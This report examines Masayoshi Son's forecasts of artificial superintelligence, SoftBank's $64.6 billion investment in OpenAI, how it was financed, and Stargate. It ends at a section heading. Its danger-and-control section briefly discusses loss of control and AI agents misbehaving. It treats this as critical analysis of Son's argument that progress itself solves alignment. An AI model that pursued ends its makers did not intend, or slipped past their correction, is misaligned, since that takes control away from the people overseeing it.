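# SoftBank and Masayoshi Son's plans for artificial superintelligence

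## What has Masayoshi Son predicted about superintelligence, and what does he say about its dangers?

Masayoshi Son, born in August 1957, is the founder, chairman and chief executive of SoftBank Group, a Japanese holding company with stakes in technology businesses. He started it in 1981 as a distributor of personal computer software and expanded it into broadband and mobile phones in the 2000s. In 2017 he launched the first of the Vision Funds, which invested heavily in technology companies. He has long said that computers will overtake the human mind, and since 2023 he has predicted AI about 10,000 times as intelligent as people, which he calls artificial superintelligence (ASI). He now says that bringing about ASI is SoftBank's mission and the reason he was born.

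Son's record as an investor is mixed. An early stake in the Chinese online retailer Alibaba paid off enormously. The office-sharing company WeWork was an expensive failure, and the Vision Fund lost $27 billion in one financial year and $32 billion in the next (Daniel, 2024, *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*). The purchase that matters most to his AI plans is Arm, the British chip designer, which SoftBank bought in 2016 for ¥3.3 trillion, a price critics called excessive. Son (2024) said in *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* that Arm had returned ¥24.6 trillion by June 2024, including the value of shares SoftBank still held.

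Two listed companies have SoftBank in their names. Son runs SoftBank Group, which owns about 90% of Arm, roughly 13% of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), and stakes in ByteDance, T-Mobile, Intel and many others. SoftBank Corp., the group's Japanese telecoms subsidiary, is listed separately in Tokyo and has its own chief executive, Junichi Miyakawa. SoftBank's *AI Will Drive Value Creation* (2024) covers his plans for AI in Japanese business.

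Son judges SoftBank Group by its net asset value (NAV), the value of its shareholdings minus its net debt. At the June 2024 shareholders' meeting, he explained that someone with ¥2 million in shares and ¥300,000 in debt really has ¥1.7 million (SoftBank Group, *第44回定時株主総会*, 2024, Japanese transcript). He checks the company's NAV every morning and advised shareholders to forget the profit-and-loss account. NAV is the company's own unaudited estimate, and it moves with share prices. Son told investors in *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider* (2026) that NAV stood at ¥74 trillion on 23 June 2026. The stock market valued SoftBank Group at half that, ¥37 trillion.

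Son's forecasts distinguish artificial general intelligence (AGI) from artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. In 2024, Son used the term for AI with one to ten times human ability, where one is an ordinary person and ten is a genius. In his usage, humans already know how to live with abilities in that range, but not with ASI. He pictures many AGIs linked together like the cells of a brain.

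### The forecasts

By his own recollection, Son made his first forecast at 17, when a magazine photograph of a microprocessor moved him to tears. He concluded that such chips would become smarter than the human brain and that this might take 50 years, or until about 2025. He told the story in an interview published in October 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*, and said the 50 years were now up.

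According to SoftBank's own history, Son made a public prediction in 2010, when he presented a "Next 30-Year Vision" for the company's thirtieth anniversary. In this vision, which extended to 2040, computers would learn and think for themselves and connect to robots. Son has since written, with hindsight, that the "brain computer" it described is precisely what people now call ASI.

He was more specific at the Mobile World Congress, the telecoms industry's annual conference, in Barcelona on 27 February 2017. According to Fortune, he said that within 30 years a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times that of the average human. Reports of the speech disagree about the multiple, so the date he gave, 2047, is better established than the IQ figure.

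The figure of 10,000 dates from SoftBank World, the group's conference for business customers, on 4 October 2023. Son said there that AGI would arrive within ten years and would be ten times as intelligent as the sum of all human intelligence, according to a Reuters report carried by CNN (2023). Taylor (2023), in *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish*, put the tenfold level at 2030. Silverman, in *'It Is Wrong to Say That AI Cannot Be Smarter Than Humans'*, put ASI, with 10,000 times human ability, 20 years away (about 2043).

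On 21 June 2024, at the shareholders' meeting, Son said that AGI would come in three to five years and ASI in about ten. AI News (2024) reported that he expected AI to reach one to ten times human intelligence by 2030 and 10,000 times by 2035. His date for 10,000 times was eight years earlier than the one he had given less than nine months before.

Son told the meeting that his public date for AGI had been conservative and that he really expected it sooner. He also said that on 11 June 2023 he had resolved to bring about ASI, and that he had kept quiet about it for a year. If so, he had already made up his mind when he gave the twenty-year date that October. By his account, he had become more willing to share his opinion, and neither statement is evidence about AI.

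Son also changed his definition of AGI. In October 2023 he defined it as AI ten times as intelligent as all of humanity combined, but eight months later it was AI one to ten times as intelligent as a single person. His AGI forecast therefore moved earlier partly because the new definition is easier to meet.

In January 2025, at the launch of the US data centre venture Stargate, Son said AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow (WBUR, 2025). In a June 2026 interview with CNBC, he moved his date for superintelligence forward again, to "the next two years". According to Quartz's (2026) report on the interview, Son said he had privately been thinking of four years when he earlier predicted ten.

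If Son's account is accurate, his private date for ASI has not changed, since four years from June 2024 and two years from June 2026 both fall in mid-2028. But that is hard to reconcile with the 2024 transcript, in which he admitted to being cautious about AGI but told shareholders he believed from the bottom of his heart that ASI was around ten years off. Either he misdescribed his view to shareholders then, or his later account makes his forecasting record look better than it was.

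Son widened his predicted time frame for ASI again in his letter of 24 June 2026, writing that "bringing ASI to life" would be the challenge of his 70s, which run from August 2027 to August 2037. He had once planned to hand over SoftBank in his 60s. He now intends to lead it for another 10 or 15 years, according to Jiji Press' *Masayoshi Son Vows to Lead SoftBank Group for Another Decade* (2026).

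| When Son said it | Forecast | Falls due |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Computers at 1,000 times average human IQ (multiple disputed) | 2047 |
| October 2023 | AGI, at ten times all humanity combined | 2030 or 2033 |
| October 2023 | ASI, at 10,000 times human ability | about 2043 |
| June 2024 | AGI, at one to ten times a person | 2027 to 2029 |
| June 2024 | ASI, at 10,000 times human ability | 2034 or 2035 |
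| Early June 2026 | Superintelligence | mid-2028 |
| 24 June 2026 | ASI "in my 70s" | 2027 to 2037 |

### Ten thousand times what?

Son told the 2024 meeting that he had chosen the figure of 10,000 himself, that nobody else had named one, and that 100 would do just as well, since a human genius would be equally outmatched. He named no test or unit. His baseline for comparison has also changed, from the average person (2017) to humanity's combined intelligence (2023, for AGI) to the cleverest genius alive (2024).

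The claim doesn't make sense in terms of IQ, because an IQ score places a person relative to other people, with 100 as the average, on a scale with no true zero. "1,000 times the IQ" is therefore as meaningless as "twice as hot" in degrees Celsius. One could instead count the amount of work done, so that a system equal to 10,000 employees scored 10,000, but Son ruled that out in 2024 when he said he meant something 10,000 times smarter, not the intelligence of 10,000 people. In the October 2026 interview he gave the multiple as 1,000, "however you define it", and the number is best read as meaning "beyond comparison".

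Some of Son's related predictions can be checked. He has written that ASI could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level. In 2023 he tied the tenfold level to a complete switch to self-driving vehicles and to scientific advances worthy of a Nobel Prize. Fortune (2026) reported his forecast that AI-related industries will make up about 20% of the world's GDP in 2040. He repeated the forecast in October and put the sum at $46 trillion, which implies a world economy of $230 trillion. Checking it would require deciding which industries count as AI-related.

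Son's predicted dates for AGI have held up better than his predictions of how many times smarter than people AI will become. When he spoke in October 2023, opinion was split on how soon AGI would arrive. Taylor's report also cited Elon Musk, who thought AI might be "vastly smarter" than any human as early as 2025, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who thought developers were very close. It also quoted Nick Clegg of Meta, who found many current systems "quite stupid", and a neuroscientist, Christina Maher, who doubted that human-level AI would come any time soon. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own codebase. A date of 2027 to 2029 for AI that matches people at most intellectual work no longer looks eccentric. According to the profile in CEOInterviews' *Masayoshi Son on AI impact*, Son thinks ChatGPT has already passed AGI on many subjects,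 although his 2024 definition required AI to surpass people on all fronts.

Son bases his two-year date for superintelligence on a different argument. He told CNBC that he had learned from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and from its engineers that one model is now designing the next. He reasoned that human engineers will not keep up once each model builds a cleverer successor. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it is a serious idea. But in the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported less than Son described. OpenAI would not comment on unreleased models. It pointed to GPT-5.3-Codex, early versions of which its staff had used to diagnose training runs, oversee deployment and evaluate test results. Anthropic defined the milestone as an AI that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. It wrote that it had not reached that point, but that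 it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". An OpenAI paper that June found "early signs" of recursive self-improvement. The leading developers see the same process under way, but none of these statements supports Son's prediction of something 10,000 times cleverer than a person by mid-2028.

### The business plan

Son told shareholders in June 2025 that he wanted SoftBank to become the biggest platform provider for ASI within ten years, and compared that position to those of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, whose markets tend to reward a single winner (Free Malaysia Today, *SoftBank aims to become top 'artificial super intelligence' platform provider*). A year later, the stated goal was to become the "No. 1 ASI Platform Provider" in Japan and in the world.

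Son's plan has four parts: AI models, chips, infrastructure and robots. He likens them to the corners of an Othello board, because a player who holds the corners can turn the rest of the board late in the game. For models he relies on OpenAI. For chips he has Arm, which he argues will become more important. The first phase of the AI boom relied mainly on graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once. Son thinks agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, will rely more on the general-purpose processors that Arm designs. Infrastructure means data centres and their power supply, with large projects announced in Ohio and France. In robotics, SoftBank has stakes in more than 30 companies and agreed in October 2025 to buy the robotics business of the Swiss engineering group ABB. Son wrote in his letter that he expected the deal to close in late 2026.

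Constellation Research's *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son* quotes him telling the June 2026 meeting that "we will control the 4 corners". SoftBank controls Arm, but it does not control at least one of the corners, the model, because it is a minority shareholder in OpenAI. Son himself says the model is the corner that governs intelligence. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run the platforms that made them dominant, whereas much of what SoftBank has is shares in companies that other people run. Son responds that he is not a passive investor, since he often holds the largest stake, knows each chief executive well and gets the companies to work together.

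He has attached a financial target to all this, a NAV of ¥1 quadrillion (¥1,000 trillion) in 2042, or about $6.2 trillion at the exchange rate in his letter. Fortune (2026) put it at $6.4 trillion. Starting from ¥74 trillion, NAV has to multiply by 13.5 in 16 years:

(1,000 ÷ 74)^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 0.177, or about 18% growth a year.

Son presents this as a continuation of SoftBank's past growth. By his figures, the company's value grew 15 times between 1994 and 2010 and 25 times between 2010 and 2026, or about 18% and 22% a year. The 1994–2010 figure is inexact because it compares SoftBank's stock market value in 1994 with its NAV in 2010. Percentages also obscure how much larger the next increase would have to be. SoftBank would need to add ¥926 trillion over the next 16 years, compared with the ¥71 trillion it added over the last 16.

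The target is also oddly modest for someone who expects superintelligence in 2028. It implies that SoftBank's value will grow more slowly than it did in the smartphone years. One might expect faster growth if machines beyond human comprehension arrive that soon and SoftBank is their leading platform.

### Danger and control

In Barcelona in 2017, Son was asked whether such machines could endanger humankind. He said AI would be "our partner" if people used it right and a risk if they misused it, and he has kept to that answer since.

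In 2023, Son emphasized the danger of not using AI. "Do you want to be a goldfish?" he asked his audience at SoftBank World. He meant that companies and people who declined to use AI would fall as far behind its users as animals are behind humans. The headline of a later article in The Standard, *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish*, extends the comparison to humans in general. That is more alarming, though Son has not usually drawn an alarming conclusion from it.

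Son came closest to doubt at the June 2024 shareholder meeting. He asked what work and human beings would be if machines surpassed people 10,000 times over, and whether it was all right to make such machines at all. He said shareholders should press these questions as the Greek philosophers did. In his own answer, he spoke of his father, who had died of cancer the year before, and his mother, who had suffered a stroke. He believed that an intelligence far beyond ours could prevent such suffering where human intelligence could not. His argument is about how much good ASI might do and doesn't address whether people could control it.

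In his June 2026 letter, Son wrote that ASI must be "guided by wisdom" and work in harmony with human reason and morality. He denied that it would replace people and called it a tool, a colleague and a partner. He did not explain how a developer would build wisdom into a system or test for it. Around the same time, when he announced the French data centres beside President Emmanuel Macron, he argued that because the United States and China were going fast, Europe, Japan and the rest of Asia had to go fast too, for national security.

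On 4 October 2026, at an event in Kyoto on the sidelines of the Science and Technology in Society forum, Son said that superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous" and that countries must build trust to control the threat. Bloomberg, which had the original report, called the remark uncharacteristic, according to Constantin (2026) in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous"*. It came after months of security breaches involving AI models. Son said humanity no longer had the luxury of "having human fight against human". Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告*, paraphrased him as ranking the threat from powerful AI models above conflict between people. That paraphrase could cover more than misuse, but "the wrong hands" suggests he was concerned about who holds the technology. His appeal for trust between countries also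 fits poorly with his remarks in France four months earlier, when he gave rivalry as the reason to hurry.

The interview in which Son recalled his prediction at 17 appeared within ten days of the Kyoto speech, and in it he argued against slowing down. Christine Anderson interviewed him for *Inside Blackstone*, a podcast by the investment firm Blackstone. Blackstone had announced the series on 16 September, and the video was online by 13 October, when nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026) embedded it. Son gives his age as 69, which puts the recording after his birthday in August, but it may have taken place before or after the Kyoto speech. The interview and his warning therefore don't show that he changed his mind in either direction.

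Wallstreetcn published the fullest written account, in Chinese, so Son's exact words may differ. Anderson asked Son whether he agreed with a statement by OpenAI, the company he has backed most heavily, that the industry had not solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed. Son did not favour slowing down and said that progress is itself the solution. He compared AI to the car, which societies did not ban but regulated, with rules about alcohol, red lights and which side of the road to use. He said AI needs similar rules, along with technology to defend against cyberattacks. He added that people must stop bad AI agents from misbehaving and teach agents what is wrong, so that they are good-hearted as well as capable.

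This argument has some merit, since defenders need good AI to withstand attackers who have it, and a company that stops alone may change little. Anthropic also made the second point in 2026, but concluded that a collective slowdown among the laboratories "would likely be a good thing".

Son comes closest to treating loss of control as a danger separate from misuse in his remark about misbehaving agents. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues ends its makers did not intend and can no longer correct, even if they mean well. Son's remedy is to teach the agents better. But the statement Anderson had read to him was about whether developers can do that reliably, and whether they could tell if they had failed. Son overlooks the same problem in his car comparison. Traffic rules work because police and courts can catch drivers and understand what they did. Son expects systems that no genius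 could match and whose development human engineers could not follow. If he is right, he needs to explain who would enforce the rules, and he has not done so in these speeches and letters.

In a video shown at the June 2024 meeting, SoftBank Group ranked "responsible AI" as its most important sustainability issue and made a general promise to set up a system of AI governance across the group. A search found no SoftBank Group policy on superintelligence or loss of control, and no safety research that the company funds, though either may exist.

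## How much has SoftBank put into OpenAI, and how did it pay?

SoftBank began investing in OpenAI in September 2024. By October 2026 it had paid $64.6 billion for about 13% of the company, mostly through Vision Fund 2.

SoftBank's first purchases of OpenAI shares came to $2.2 billion. OpenAI's main funding round in autumn 2024 valued it at $157 billion. SoftBank made its first very large commitment on 31 March 2025, when it agreed to invest up to $40 billion and to pass up to $10 billion of that on to other investors. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gives a "pre-money" valuation of $260 billion, meaning OpenAI's worth before the new cash arrived. If OpenAI had not restructured its for-profit arm by about the end of the year, the second payment would shrink from $30 billion to $10 billion. OpenAI reorganised in October. SoftBank itself paid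 $7.5 billion in April and $22.5 billion on 26 December, which took its stake to about 11%, according to TechInformed. Other investors supplied a further $11 billion.

Two months later, SoftBank committed another $30 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, nearly three times the earlier price. It planned to pay in three equal installments (SoftBank Group, *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). It paid the first in April (SoftBank Group, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026), the second in July (SoftBank Group, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026) and the last in October (Singh, *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*, 2026).

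| Date of payment | Amount | OpenAI's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| From September 2024 | $2.2 billion | $157 billion (including new money) |
| April 2025 | $7.5 billion | $260 billion (before new money) |
| 26 December 2025 | $22.5 billion | $260 billion (before new money) |
| Other purchases, year to March 2026 | $2.4 billion | not disclosed |
| 1 April 2026 | $10 billion | $730 billion (before new money) |
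| 1 July 2026 | $10 billion | $730 billion (before new money) |
| 1 October 2026 | $10 billion | $730 billion (before new money) |
| **Total** | **$64.6 billion** | |

The payments SoftBank announced and the total it reports differ by $2.4 billion. That total includes indirect investments, and SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026) mentions units in an employee vehicle. These probably explain at least some of the gap.

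The last $30 billion raised SoftBank's stake by only about two percentage points, from 11% to about 13%. OpenAI raised $122 billion in that round, which valued it at $852 billion afterwards. SoftBank's $30 billion bought about 3.5% of the company, but the new shares diluted its existing 11% to about 9.4%. The 13% leaves out warrants held by the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent. These are rights to acquire more shares, so SoftBank's percentage would fall if the Foundation used them.

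### A gain without a sale

OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so SoftBank estimates their fair value every quarter and books any change as a profit or loss. If it pays $10 billion for shares and later values them at $15 billion, it reports a $5 billion gain, although it has received no cash.

By the end of September 2026, SoftBank had paid $54.6 billion for its OpenAI stake, which it valued at $99.6 billion, a gain of $45 billion. The gain was the same at the end of June, so the stake's value rose over the quarter only by the $10 billion SoftBank paid in July. All of the gain comes from shares SoftBank bought before the 2026 payments.

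SoftBank's valuation of its OpenAI stake is close to the value implied by the February round. A 13 per cent stake at $852 billion is worth about $111 billion, and SoftBank's September valuation plus the October payment comes to $109.6 billion. SoftBank supplied about a quarter of the money in the February round. Other investors supplied the rest, so SoftBank did not set the price alone, but it might not get that much if it tried to sell a stake this large.

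Between July and September 2025, SoftBank also recorded a gain of ¥1.18 trillion on OpenAI shares it had not yet bought. It had the right to buy them at the March price, and OpenAI had become more valuable since then.

### What the stake gives SoftBank

SoftBank's newest OpenAI shares are preferred shares, which convert into common shares if OpenAI goes public. The 2025 commitment was for securities convertible into preferred shares with a "1x liquidation preference", which entitles holders to their original investment back before common shareholders receive anything in a sale or winding-up.

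SoftBank mentions no board seat, special vote or say over OpenAI's safety decisions in either of its two main investment announcements. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the company SoftBank invested in, and a safety committee of the Foundation can halt a model's release. However, SoftBank's chief risk officer, Ichimura (2026), wrote in *Message from Our Chief Risk Officer (CRO)* that his team receives updates on OpenAI's business and operations through the Vision Funds.

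A shareholder as large as SoftBank may have informal influence over OpenAI, especially while OpenAI needs money. SoftBank could use that influence by attaching conditions to its funding, as it did in the 2025 deal, when it made as much as $20 billion depend on OpenAI's restructuring. That condition concerned how OpenAI divides its profits among investors. SoftBank announced no comparable condition about safety.

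### Where the money came from

SoftBank doesn't match each dollar it raises to a particular investment, and the same cash pays for chip companies, data centres and old debts. In the year to March 2026 it invested $44 billion in total, including its purchase of the US chip designer Ampere. In SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review*, its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, listed the funding as $15 billion of bridge loans and $49.6 billion from selling holdings and issuing bonds. A bridge loan is a short-term loan that lets the borrower invest immediately while it arranges longer-term funding to replace the loan.

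SoftBank's best-known sale was of its entire stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in October 2025. The sale raised $5.83 billion, some of which SoftBank planned to put into OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). SoftBank also sold shares in T-Mobile and its German parent, Deutsche Telekom. AlphaSense's *SoftBank Group Corp. Earnings* put the total proceeds from selling shares in all three companies, including Nvidia, at $21.3 billion for April to December 2025.

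SoftBank also raised money through margin loans, which are secured on shares. At the end of June 2026, its financing subsidiaries owed ¥3.2 trillion against Arm shares worth ¥53.1 trillion, and ¥1.2 trillion against SoftBank Corp. shares worth ¥4.0 trillion. The Arm loan in particular has a wide margin of safety. If the share price falls below a set level, the borrower has to add collateral or repay early. SoftBank says the level that triggers early repayment on its main margin loans is about 20–40% of the collateral's initial value. If the borrower fails to pay, lenders can take the pledged shares but have no claim on the rest of SoftBank Group.

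SoftBank arranged a much larger bridge loan, of up to $40 billion, for the 2026 payments. The lenders were JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and three Japanese banks, Mizuho, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG. The loan was unsecured and due on 25 March 2027, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank had borrowed $30 billion of it by July, but Goto linked only $20 billion of that to OpenAI. The agreement also allowed general corporate uses, and in the same months SoftBank repaid the last $12 billion of its 2025 bridge loans, some of which had paid for Ampere.

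SoftBank then began trying to replace the bridge loan. It hoped to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI shares, but lenders doubted the valuation, and by May it had cut the target to $6 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). Talks stalled. In July SoftBank reopened them at $10 billion and offered a guarantee from the parent company, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*. A subsidiary of Vision Fund 2 signed the deal on 5 August with a group that included Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Mizuho and the investment firm Apollo, according to 赛道趋势合集 (2026), in *软银集团100亿美元贷款协议*.

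Singh found that the formal collateral for this loan, which SoftBank calls a "loan using OpenAI shares", is the borrower's cash account. SoftBank has not pledged the shares themselves, though many reports describe them as collateral. If the value of OpenAI's preferred shares falls significantly, the borrower may still have to put up more cash or repay the loan. A drop in OpenAI's value could therefore drain cash from SoftBank when its other AI holdings were probably falling too.

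SoftBank's next loan came in September, when about 20 banks lent it $11.87 billion for two years, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* that SoftBank had sought $10 billion. This is almost certainly the second $10 billion loan that Chinese media had described as under negotiation in August. SoftBank also turned to the high-yield, or "junk", bond market, where borrowers pay more interest because rating agencies consider them riskier.

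SoftBank Group announced in *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026) that it would repay the remaining $25.9 billion of the bridge loan on 15 September, six months early. The August and September loans total $21.87 billion, so new borrowing could have funded most of the repayment, but SoftBank did not itemise the sources.

| Source | Amount | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of Nvidia, T-Mobile and Deutsche Telekom shares, April to December 2025 | $21.3 billion | Includes $5.83 billion from Nvidia |
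| 2025 bridge loans | $15 billion | Repaid by June 2026, partly with later borrowing |
| Margin loans on Arm and SoftBank Corp. shares | about $27 billion owed in June 2026 | Fund the whole group, not only OpenAI |
| March 2026 bridge loan | $30 billion borrowed, of a possible $40 billion | Early repayment set for 15 September 2026 |
| Loan using OpenAI shares, August 2026 | $10 billion | Probably replaced part of the bridge loan |
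| Bank loan, September 2026 | $11.87 billion | Probably replaced part of the bridge loan |

The last three headline figures, $40 billion, $10 billion and $11.87 billion, add up to almost the whole cost of SoftBank's stake, but the total overstates how much it borrowed in those six months. SoftBank never borrowed the full $40 billion before the September repayment, and the two later loans seem to have replaced much of what it had borrowed. It had planned to use another $10 billion of the bridge loan for the October payment, but did not say in its September notice whether it still would.

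### How much debt SoftBank allows itself

SoftBank uses its loan-to-value ratio (LTV), its net debt divided by the value of its shareholdings, to limit its borrowing. Its policy is to keep LTV below 25% in normal circumstances and below 35% in extraordinary ones. It also aims to hold enough cash to redeem the bonds due over the next two years.

At the end of March 2026, SoftBank reported NAV of ¥40.1 trillion and LTV of 17%. Since NAV is holdings minus net debt, these two figures give the rest:

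Holdings: 40.1 ÷ (1 − 0.17) ≈ ¥48.3 trillion

Net debt: 48.3 − 40.1 = ¥8.2 trillion

If the holdings lost 30% of their value, they would be worth ¥33.8 trillion. The debt would stay the same, so LTV would rise to 8.2 ÷ 33.8, or about 24%, just inside the normal limit.

| Basis | Holdings | Net debt | LTV | LTV after a 30% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of March 2026 | ¥48.3 trillion | ¥8.2 trillion | 17% | 24% |
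| End of June 2026 | ¥83.1 trillion | ¥10.8 trillion | 13% | 19% |
| June holdings, main share prices at 5 August | ¥69.0 trillion | ¥10.7 trillion | 16% | 22% |
| The same, plus the July and October OpenAI payments | ¥72.2 trillion | ¥13.9 trillion | 19% | 27% |

The last row is a rough estimate that assumes SoftBank borrowed all of the $20 billion, the new shares are worth what it paid, and nothing else changed. On those assumptions, a 30% fall would take SoftBank past its normal limit but not its emergency limit.

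SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio fell between March and June because Arm's share price rose sharply. SoftBank's debt grew by ¥2.6 trillion over those three months, but Arm's rise added ¥30 trillion to its holdings. At the end of June, Arm made up 60% of the holdings and OpenAI roughly 18%, so SoftBank's capacity to borrow for OpenAI depends heavily on Arm's share price. By 5 August, Arm's shares had dropped from $355 to $275, and SoftBank's estimate of its net asset value had fallen from ¥72.3 trillion to ¥58.3 trillion.

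SoftBank's definition of LTV also leaves out some debt. SoftBank excludes the margin loans and subtracts the same amount from the value of the pledged shares, reasoning that lenders can claim only those shares. It counts only half of certain hybrid bonds, which have some features of equity. Without these adjustments, the June figures are ¥16.3 trillion of net debt and ¥87.8 trillion of holdings, and LTV is 18.5% instead of 13%.

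The "loan using OpenAI shares" could have a similar effect. SoftBank normally leaves Vision Fund 2's debts out of its own net debt and deducts them from the fund's value. If it treats this loan the same way, using it to repay the bridge loan would lower the reported LTV without reducing the group's total debt.

### Profits, losses and ratings

SoftBank made a net profit of ¥5.0 trillion in the year to March 2026, which Goto called the highest ever recorded by a Japanese company. It owed that record to its gains on OpenAI, which came to ¥6.1 trillion in just two quarters of that year, more than the whole group's net profit. Interest and other finance costs rose from ¥582 billion to ¥772 billion, according to SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026). In April to June 2026 they were ¥329 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier.

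SoftBank lost ¥1.115 trillion between July and September, when analysts had expected a small profit. Dow Jones' *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026) attributed the loss partly to a $3.7 billion charge on power equipment for US data centres and partly to declines in the value of investments such as the online retailer Coupang. SoftBank lost ¥768 billion over the half-year, compared with a profit of ¥2.9 trillion a year earlier, according to 日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (2026).

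OpenAI did not cause this loss, since its valuation barely changed apart from the new payment. But a year earlier, a ¥2.2 trillion gain on OpenAI accounted for most of SoftBank's ¥2.5 trillion quarterly profit. SoftBank needs a new, higher valuation of OpenAI to report another gain like that, and under the same accounting a lower valuation would produce a loss.

By 10 November, SoftBank's share price had more than halved from its June peak and was down 12% for the year, after rising 92% in 2025. It has also swung sharply from day to day. Kageyama (2026), in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, reports that the shares rose nearly 14% in the trading session before the results. They fell by as much as 11% the next morning.

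The US rating agency S&P rates SoftBank BB+, one step below investment grade. In March 2026, it lowered the outlook from stable to negative over SoftBank's liquidity and asset quality, and placed OpenAI among the holdings with the "weakest credit quality", according to The Next Web. S&P restored the stable outlook in July because Arm's rise in value had reduced SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio. In August, S&P analyst Makiko Yoshimura still called OpenAI's credit "very weak", citing innovation risk and strong competition, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SoftBank's AI Funding Plans to Face Reckoning at Earnings*. The Japanese agency JCR rates SoftBank A, with a negative outlook.

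### The argument over a bubble

Singh's main objection is that SoftBank depends on OpenAI in too many ways. OpenAI's valuation supports SoftBank's profits and net asset value, its share value affects the terms of a loan, and OpenAI is due to rent data centres that SoftBank is helping to build. If OpenAI grew more slowly than planned, several of these sources of support could weaken together. Semafor's *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets* (2026) criticised the loan because SoftBank had bought part of its OpenAI stake with money from many of the same lenders. Son borrowed against Alibaba in the past, but Alibaba was profitable.

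SoftBank's trouble arranging that loan is some evidence for the critics' view. In April it paid for shares at a $730 billion valuation, but by May banks were unwilling to lend it $10 billion against a stake it valued at nearly nine times that amount. Lenders may only have been cautious about an unfamiliar kind of collateral, and they agreed to the full amount in August, after SoftBank had offered them more protection.

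SoftBank could lose money on OpenAI even if Son is right about AI's growth. He has dismissed talk of a bubble as "an insult to AI" and predicts that AI-related industries will make up a fifth of the world economy by 2040, which may make today's spending look small. But SoftBank may still have paid too much for OpenAI, or it may be unable to sustain its borrowing through a long slump before then. Investors in the 1990s were right that the internet would transform business, and many still lost their money on internet companies.

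Goto defends the borrowing more narrowly. He wrote in July that SoftBank cannot fully control its NAV but can control its LTV by selling shares, borrowing against them or issuing hybrid bonds. He expects investment returns to exceed interest costs, as they did with Alibaba and Arm. SoftBank has kept within its limits so far, and its LTV was 20.6% at the end of 2025, even after the $22.5 billion payment. But it would have to sell shares or raise money when share prices were low and lenders nervous. Ichimura, who calls AI investment highly uncertain, wrote that his team tests what would happen if financing did not go to plan. Neither his message nor SoftBank's August briefing includes the results.

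In November, with share prices down and companies paying more to borrow, Goto said it was not the time to invest aggressively. Analysts at the investment bank Macquarie were also cautious about the near term. They said SoftBank's broad exposure to AI had made it more sensitive to the sell-off, but they still considered its finances resilient. By then, SoftBank had paid the last of its OpenAI commitment. It can still limit new spending, but to reduce its exposure to OpenAI it would now have to find a buyer for some of its OpenAI shares.

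## What is SoftBank building under Stargate and beyond it?

SoftBank's plans for data centres in the United States began with Stargate. President Donald Trump announced the venture on 21 January 2025 alongside Son, Altman and Larry Ellison, the founder of the software and cloud company Oracle (Fortune, 2025). In a joint statement, *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), SoftBank Group and OpenAI said the new company intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI and would start deploying $100 billion "immediately". SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX were to provide the first equity. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and Son was to be chairman. The partners did not say how much each would contribute or how much of the total they would borrow.

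Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival AI company, quickly objected on X that the partners did not have the money. He claimed that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that this was wrong and invited him to visit the first site, where work had begun.

Later spending supports each of them in part. SoftBank has since paid $64.6 billion for OpenAI shares, so it could clearly raise far more than $10 billion. But it raised much of that after the announcement, and OpenAI can spend the money on salaries as well as computers. SoftBank's identifiable payments for US data centres and their power supply are much smaller, and include $500 million for shares in its subsidiary SB Energy in January 2026 and about $9.5 billion for power equipment by the end of September.

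Stargate soon included much that SoftBank was not building, so the $500 billion figure is a poor guide to SoftBank's own construction. Oracle's cloud service runs the flagship campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI was already training and running models when the partners announced five more sites in September 2025. According to SoftBank Group's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate*, the partners had reviewed more than 300 proposals from over 30 states. Oracle was to develop some of the five sites, while SoftBank's were in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas.

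### The sites

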